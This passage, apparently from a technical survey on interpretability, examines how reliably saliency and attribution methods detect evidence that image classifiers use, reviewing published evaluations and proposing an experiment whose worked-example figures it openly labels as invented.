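Networks trained to resist small misleading changes to the image leaked much less. Their gradient maps highlighted the digit and suppressed the other block. Shah and colleagues found a similar difference on photographs. They trained new networks on images that kept only the 20% of pixels with the largest gradients or only the 20% with the smallest. For an ordinary DenseNet121, the large-gradient pixels gave about 5 percentage points less accuracy than the small-gradient ones. For InceptionV3 and VGG11, they gave 2 and 1 points more. For networks trained to resist small changes, they gave about 15 points more.

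In these experiments, the uninformative block was still connected to the output, so a network could in principle have responded to it. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) removes this possibility in one of three designs, all of which combine several pictures in a grid:

| Design | What can affect the score for one picture's class |
|---|---|
| GridPG | every picture in the grid |
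| DiPart | that picture, and parts of its neighbours within the receptive fields |
| DiFull | only that picture |

In DiFull, any attribution to another picture is an error, because changing that picture can't affect the score. DiPart is closer to an ordinary network, since it doesn't change the convolutional filters and separates the pictures only when the responses are pooled. If the receptive fields are small, the two designs give very similar results.

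*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same designs but sorts each method's maps from best to worst, then averages them in groups. Most methods performed consistently on most inputs but differed markedly in their best and worst cases. Lei and colleagues' average shares would not show such differences.

### Signals that no single pixel carries

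Under rule 90, a single cell gives no evidence of the class, so results from planted watermarks and digits apply only partly. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) studied signals that exist only in combinations of inputs.

Their simplest example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and some interference, d. The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign, so neither is informative alone. The network sees

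x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d.

The ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which uses x₃ to cancel the interference. If s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 0.5, the gradients for the three inputs are 2, 1 and −1. Saliency therefore gives x₃ 25% of the total, the same share as x₂, although x₃ contains only interference.

Gjølbye and colleagues propose a correction called PatternLocal. It starts from a linear approximation of the network, like the one LIME fits, and replaces each input's weight with a measure of how the input varies with the approximation's output on nearby data. In the example, x₃ doesn't vary with that output, so its score falls to zero.

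The researchers tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of 64-by-64 images containing shapes like Tetris pieces in noise. In one version, every image has the same two shapes, and the class depends on the combination of their signs. In another, the shape's position and rotation vary between images. The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed. Smoothing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels related, so a network can use one pixel to reduce the noise in another. The researchers varied the strength of the shapes relative to the noise and only used networks with at least 90% accuracy.

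PatternLocal put more of its attribution inside the shapes than the other attribution methods did, both for the sign combinations and for the moving shapes. But with moving shapes in smoothed noise, two standard edge detectors did as well or better. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so a map can score well on this test just by marking sharp outlines. The edge detectors did badly on brain scans with artificial lesions, which have softer edges.

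These comparisons may also overstate how well the attribution methods work. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings against the correct answers, separately for every dataset and signal strength. Researchers trying to find out what a network uses can't do this, because they don't have the correct answers.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built 21 small non-image tasks from the logical operations AND, OR and exclusive or, and added inputs that had no effect on the answer. Their main results cover only small convolutional networks and transformers that reached 100% accuracy. They counted an error if any input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

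| Method | Samples with an error |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 25% |
| Deconvolution | 31% |
| Feature permutation | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | 49% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 53% |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from altered inputs, and the two Grad-CAM methods make coarse maps from a late layer of the network. All 14 methods had trouble with exclusive or, the operation in rule 90. Schwenke and Atzmueller chose the best treatment of negative scores for each method, which lowered the error rates.

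This is a strict test, because a single misplaced score counts as an error. A quadrant's share adds up 625 scores, which should reduce the effect of individual errors, and averaging over images could reduce it further. But averaging works only if scores from different inputs are comparable. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested this by averaging the scores for each input value and using the averages as weights in a simple classifier. Integrated gradients had the fewest errors within samples, but its classifier agreed with the network only about 50% of the time, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM. Some of the disagreement arises because a classifier that adds up one weight per input can't reproduce an exclusive or. Fractional importance puts every map on the same scale, but it can't correct a ranking that is already wrong within an image.

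### Changing the strength of the signal

Zhou and colleagues trained groups of five networks with the same alteration in the same region, but varied how visible it was, for example by changing a watermark's font size. Only the alteration predicted the labels, which were otherwise random, so each network had to rely on it completely. The alteration should therefore have received nearly 100% of the attribution at every level of visibility, but SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. A small share of the attribution can therefore mean that a signal is faint, even if the network depends on it entirely.

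In another experiment, they varied how much the network needed the alteration. They increased r from 0.5, where the birds were useless for predicting the label, to 1, where the birds and the alteration both determined it. The Shapley value gives a standard for how the credit should change. If a(M), a(O) and a(M, O) are the accuracies possible with the altered region, with the original content and with both, and a(∅) is the accuracy of guessing, the altered region's credit is

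½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(O)].

For a perfect classifier, this share is at least 1.5 − r, which is 100% at r = 0.5, 70% at r = 0.8 and 50% at r = 1. SHAP showed a clear decline for watermarks. Plain gradients stayed within the predicted range for watermarks too, but only in the class that had them. Neither method showed the trend for the other alterations.

The same formula gives a target for the quadrants. Suppose the intact quadrant alone allows 100% accuracy and the shuffled rows alone allow 70%. The credit for the shuffled rows is ½ [0.7 − 0.5 + 1 − 1] = 0.1. The total credit is 0.5, so the shuffled rows should get a 20% share, even though removing them would not lower accuracy. This share reflects the accuracy the rows make possible, and a particular network may use them less.

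Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, varied the strength of a signal by changing how often it appeared in training. Training feature attribution scores the pixels of a training image by their influence on the prediction for a test image, whereas the pixel maps discussed so far all score the pixels of the image being classified.

The method first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for the test image and for each training image. A training step on a training image would improve the test prediction if the two gradients point in similar directions, and worsen it if they point in opposite directions. The method then measures how much a slight change to each pixel of the training image would change the similarity between the gradients.

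Bacha and George trained small networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars. They added a coloured patch to the corner of some of the dog pictures, and trained a network for each of 17 proportions of patched dog pictures, from 0% to 100%. They then tested the networks on pictures of ships with the patch added. The higher the proportion of patched dog pictures in training, the more of the patched ships the networks misclassified.

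At each proportion of patched dogs, they took five patched ships and found the ten training images that most harmed each prediction. In each training image, they kept the 10% of pixels with the highest scores and measured the share that fell inside the patch. That share rose with the proportion of patched dogs, so the maps followed the network's growing reliance on the patch.

But part of the increase may come from the number of images that have the patch. When few dogs have it, fewer of the harmful training images can contain it, and images without the patch can't have high-scoring pixels inside it. Comparing only patched training images would show whether the maps had become better at finding the patch.

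Bacha and George also give an example of a signal that a user wouldn't know to look for. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, because there was no square to highlight. A user would have no reason to suspect the square from that map. But the training images that most influenced the prediction were pictures of sheep with the square.

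### How many images a weak signal needs

Weak evidence can disappear from the shares. Suppose a map gives every quadrant a noise score of 1, and the network's use of evidence adds 4 to the intact quadrant and 0.2 to the quadrant with shuffled rows.

| Quadrant | Evidence | Total score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 5 | 61.0% |
| Shuffled rows | 0.2 | 1.2 | 14.6% |
| Shuffled columns | 0 | 1 | 12.2% |
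| All pixels shuffled | 0 | 1 | 12.2% |

The network uses the shuffled rows, but their share of the attribution is only 2.4 percentage points above those of the two unused quadrants. If shares vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two independent shares has a standard deviation of 10√2, or 14.1 points, so one image isn't enough to detect a 2.4-point difference. The average difference over n images has a standard error of 14.1/√n.

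With about 130 images, a true difference of 2.4 points would equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. Random variation would still push the measured difference below the threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, one needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 10² / 2.44² ≈ 264 images.

The shares in one image aren't quite independent, because they add up to 100%. If all four shares vary equally and are equally related, the number rises to 352.

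Lei and colleagues averaged about 1,000 images, but used up to 13 images per rule, and images made by the same rule are not independent because they have similar textures and went through a network with the same weights. If that network has an unusual bias toward one kind of quadrant, all the maps for that rule will show it.

If the differences measured in two images from the same rule have correlation ρ, the number of images needed grows by a factor of 1 + 12ρ. The table starts from 264 images.

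| ρ | Images needed | Independent images that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 264 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 581 | 455 |
| 0.3 | 1,214 | 217 |
| 0.5 | 1,848 | 143 |

A sample of 1,000 images is too small once ρ is above about 0.23. Adding more images per rule helps only a little. At ρ = 0.3, a sample with 13 images per rule would require 94 rules, and even one with unlimited images per rule would require 80.

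A stronger intact quadrant also makes the shuffled rows harder to distinguish from noise. If its evidence doubled from 4 to 8 while the shuffled rows stayed the same, the gap between the shuffled rows and noise would shrink from 2.4 to 1.6 points, and the number of independent images needed would rise from 264 to 585. Comparing the quadrants' scores before converting them to shares would avoid this problem.

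The model also assumes that weak evidence simply adds to the noise. A saliency map takes absolute values, so evidence a fifth as large as the noise would raise the quadrant's score by only about 2%, compared with 20% in the model. The gap would be a quarter of a point, and detecting it would take about 25,000 independent images.

### Comparing regions across a dataset

With enough images, a test on the whole dataset can find differences that aren't visible in a single map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* introduces such a test, OSCAR, to check whether a network relies on a person's sex when it should be classifying something else, such as hair colour.

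OSCAR compares three networks. The first is the network being tested, trained on data in which, for example, nearly all the blond people are women. The second learns the same task from balanced data, and the third learns to recognise sex. For each image, OSCAR ranks the regions by their average attribution, then takes each region's median rank over the test set. It removes what the second network's ranking can predict from the rankings of the first and third, and correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the first and third networks' rankings are similar beyond what the task explains.

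To check whether the match is due to chance, OSCAR shuffles the region labels 10,000 times and counts how often the correlation is as strong as the real one. It also resamples the images 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 in faces, chest X-rays and brain scans.

The researchers then weakened the shortcut by adding counterexamples, up to 40% of the training data. The correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and below zero for faces. A linear probe would not have revealed this change in faces. A probe of ResNet50 could decode sex with a score of 0.982 when the shortcut was strongest and 0.972 when the training data were balanced (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

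An intervention supports the maps for faces. The researchers reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR linked to sex and strengthened those it linked to the task. This raised ResNet50's accuracy on the worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they applied the same adjustments in the wrong places, accuracy was 21.1% on average. On chest X-rays, ResNet50 improved only a little and InceptionV3 got slightly worse.

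OSCAR assumes that a region has the same meaning in every image. That is true of the quadrants in the fixed layout but not in the random layout. There, one would have to group the quadrants by treatment instead of position. Four regions are also too few for OSCAR's permutation test because they have only 24 possible orders. Even a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time, or 8% if a perfect reversal also counted.

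A better permutation test for the quadrants would randomly swap the labels "shuffled rows" and "all pixels shuffled" and recompute the average difference between the two groups. Images from the same rule aren't independent, so their labels should be swapped together. The 94 rules would give more than enough combinations.

Even a significant result would show only that the map treats the two quadrants differently, which could be due to their texture.

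## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Lei and colleagues' two explanations become four, because a network can leave a region unused for several reasons:

- Nothing usable: a network of this design can't extract any information about the class from the shuffled quadrant.
- No response: the quadrant holds usable information, but the trained network doesn't respond to it.
- Backup: the network responds to the quadrant, but only when the intact quadrant is absent.
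- Missed by the map: the output depends on the quadrant even when the intact quadrant is present, and the attribution map doesn't show it.

Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed below, and the results in the worked example are invented.

### What each explanation predicts

The experimenter would train a network on the quadrant images, as Lei and colleagues did, and then take four measurements of one partly shuffled quadrant.

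| Explanation | Accuracy of a new network trained on that quadrant alone | Original network's log-odds when the quadrant replaces part of an image of noise | Original network's log-odds when noise replaces the quadrant and the intact quadrant stays | Share of attribution, compared with a fully shuffled quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable | about 50% | no change | no change | the same |
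| No response | above 50% | no change | no change | the same |
| Backup | above 50% | rise | no change | the same, or higher with integrated gradients |
| Missed by the map | above 50% | usually rise | fall | the same |

The last column hardly varies, because all four explanations are meant to account for the same flat map. It is there to confirm that the network shows the puzzle. Integrated gradients may still assign some attribution to backup evidence, as it does with other redundant evidence.

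The two log-odds measurements can disagree. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why for a similar technique, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another. Copying part of a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted part into a normal run tests whether the part is necessary. A part can be sufficient but not necessary if another part would also be enough on its own, or necessary but not sufficient if the network needs both.

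A backup quadrant therefore has an effect in noise but not beside the intact quadrant. Conversely, if a network used shuffled rows only to confirm what it had found in the intact quadrant, the rows would have no effect in noise, but replacing them beside the intact quadrant would lower the log-odds. That is why the last row of the table includes "usually."

Measurements on the unaltered image can miss a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that a dormant backup inside a transformer can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed as a component that does nothing. They also studied how GPT-2 small, a language model, chooses the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. The correct name originally led by 2.57, and removing the three main components changed that lead by only 0.28 because eight backups compensated.

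Gong and colleagues then ranked the other components by how much their effect grew once the main three were removed. This ranking identified the backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best attribution method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. The equivalent for the quadrants is to measure how much more the shuffled rows matter once noise has replaced the intact quadrant.

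### A worked example

Suppose the experimenter tests a quadrant of shuffled rows under rule 90, with 2,000 test images for the new network and 1,000 automaton images for the other measurements. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Measurement | With shuffled rows | With noise instead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 76% | 50% | 26 ± 2 points |
| Log-odds, all other quadrants noise | −8.0 | −9.2 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
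| Log-odds, intact quadrant present | 9.20 | 9.17 | 0.03 ± 0.08 |
| Share of attribution | 17.2% | 17.1% | 0.1 ± 0.9 points |

An accuracy of 76% rules out the explanation that the shuffled quadrants contain nothing usable. It is also plausible because it falls between what two strategies would achieve. Counting the cells that agree with the rule would give about 65%, and perfectly detecting pairs of neighbouring rows that stayed together would give about 81%, since 62% of the quadrants contain such a pair.

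The rise of 1.2 in noise rules out "no response", even though the network still classifies the image as negative.

With the intact quadrant present, replacing the shuffled rows lowers the log-odds by at most 0.11, less than a tenth of the rows' effect in noise. The results therefore support the "backup" explanation. The flat map is accurate for the original image, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network can't read shuffled rows. If replacing the rows had lowered the log-odds by 1.2 and the other results had stayed the same, the map would have missed evidence that the network was using.

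The source of the 1.2 rise still needs to be checked. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a change that merely damages a network's processing can also raise the log-odds, because it lowers the network's confidence in the wrong answer. Here, any such damage would move the output from −9.2 towards zero.

The experimenter can test this by grouping the images according to how many pairs of neighbouring rows survived the shuffle. If the network detects those pairs, the log-odds should stay at −9.2 when no pair survives and rise by about 1.25 for each pair that does. An average of 0.96 surviving pairs per quadrant would then produce the overall rise of 1.2. Confusion would raise the log-odds by about the same amount in every group. If the network also detects reversed or more distant pairs, the experimenter would need to count those too.

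### Controls

| Control | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Place the quadrants at random | The network favours one corner |
| Map an untrained network too | The map follows visible texture |
| Shuffle every pixel in the noise quadrant | The "noise" still contains the pattern |
| Report each rule separately | An average hides differences between rules |
| Use a fresh permutation for each image | The network learns one fixed order |
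| Train with several random seeds | The result holds for only one network |
| Weaken the intact quadrant in steps | A reaction to an unfamiliar image looks like a backup |

Random placement controls for the fine-tuned VGG19's bias toward the top left corner, but it also changes the task. To separate the two effects, the experimenter could also train networks on fixed layouts, each with the intact quadrant in a different corner.

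*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the comparison with an untrained network as part of the randomisation check that guided backpropagation fails. After randomisation, maps from integrated gradients and input × gradient still resembled the originals in absolute value, but with the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The quadrant shares could therefore pass this check with signed scores and fail it with absolute ones, so the experimenter should compute both.

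A trained comparison network would be a stricter control. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs where a watermark either appeared mostly on dogs or was equally common in both classes. The watermark's visibility in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in its relative importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. One could similarly train a comparison network on images in which both classes contain a quadrant of shuffled rows from rule 90. That quadrant would look the same but wouldn't indicate the class, so a similar share of attribution in both networks would suggest that its appearance was the cause.

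The noise quadrant needs a full pixel shuffle because some rules, such as rule 4, produce stripes that survive when the rows and columns change places. If the experimenter compared shuffled rows with a quadrant that still had these stripes, equal shares would show only that the two regions held equally good evidence.

Results also need to be kept separate for each rule because rules differ in difficulty. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (2019) compared ResNet-18 with an ideal observer, the best detector mathematically possible. On four automata with irregular patterns, including rule 30, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive to faint patterns as the network. The network came closer to the ideal on more regular automata. A first experiment could use rules 90, 170 and 4. Training an original and a new network for each rule with each of five seeds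 would take 30 runs per architecture.

A fresh permutation matters most for the new network. If it could learn from a fixed row order, as Ivan's networks did from a fixed pixel order, its accuracy would overstate how much a network can learn from rows in an unpredictable order.

Several seeds are necessary because equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each setting they tested. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy within a setting was at most half a percentage point, but networks that predicted the same class could still have different attribution maps. Lei and colleagues' networks all started from ImageNet weights, so new seeds would mainly change the order of the training images and the starting weights of any new layers.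 That may still be enough variation, because when Apicella and colleagues varied the training order and the starting weights separately, the difference between their effects on the attributions was smaller for images than for tabular data.

The experiment should also vary the attribution method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a measure of overlap between one network's maps fell from 0.806 to 0.622 when only the method changed. Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to choices that papers leave unstated, so a report of the quadrant shares should at least state the baseline and how negative scores were handled.

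To weaken the intact quadrant, the experimenter could replace a growing fraction q of its cells with coin tosses. A rule 90 check involves three cells, and replacing any of them reduces agreement to chance, so (1 − q)³ of the evidence from the checks remains:

| Cells replaced | Evidence remaining |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 66% | 4% |

At 66%, the weakened quadrant has about as many usable checks as the quadrant of shuffled rows. At each step, the experimenter would again replace the shuffled rows with noise and measure the fall in log-odds. If the network used the shuffled rows only as a backup, the fall should appear gradually as the stronger evidence weakens. If the fall appeared only when the intact quadrant was completely gone, the network might be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of image. If the network used the shuffled rows all along and simply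 added up its evidence, the fall would be about the same at every step.

### What the design cannot decide

The "backup" and "missed by the map" explanations can both be partly true. Suppose the shuffled rows raised the log-odds by 1.2 in noise, and replacing them beside the intact quadrant lowered the log-odds by 0.4. The output would then depend on the rows, but two thirds of their possible effect would appear only when the intact quadrant was gone. Reporting both numbers would be better than choosing a label. Such cases may be common. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backups made up for only about 70% of a lost component's effect.

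An average can also combine images that draw different responses from the network. Under rule 90, 38% of the quadrants have no neighbouring rows left in their original order, and a network may not respond to these at all but respond strongly to the rest. Sorting the images by surviving row pairs helps with this difference, but only because the experimenter already knows what evidence to look for.

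The backup label also does not explain how the network produces its response. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) studies whether a high score on an altered image comes from the same internal features as the original prediction. In an image of noise, the shuffled rows might affect the output through features that matter little in ordinary images. One would have to examine the network's activations to find out.

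The new network and the original may each learn evidence that the other doesn't. When Carter and colleagues trained networks on random pixels, for example, the new networks learned evidence that the originals had not. If the original network doesn't respond to such evidence, the experimenter would need a linear probe to find out whether the original has a detector for it.

The new network may also fail where the original succeeds, because the original can reuse filters it learned from the intact quadrant, while the new network has to discover the rule from the few rows that stayed together. An accuracy of 50% would then wrongly suggest that the shuffled rows contain nothing usable. If the original network responded to those rows, that would correct the mistake. If it didn't, the experimenter could train the new network on intact quadrants first and then on shuffled rows. If that also failed,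 it would show only that this design and training procedure could not extract the evidence.

Applying the results to photographs would be harder still. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that automata may not capture all the variety in real photographs. The quadrants of an automaton image follow the same rule, but in a photograph of a dog, one quadrant may contain the head and another only grass. Nobody can measure how much evidence survives when these quadrants are shuffled, and there is no obvious equivalent of a noise quadrant that removes the evidence while leaving the image familiar to the network. An experiment on photographs would need planted patterns of known strength, and its results might still not apply to the evidence networks normally find in photographs.
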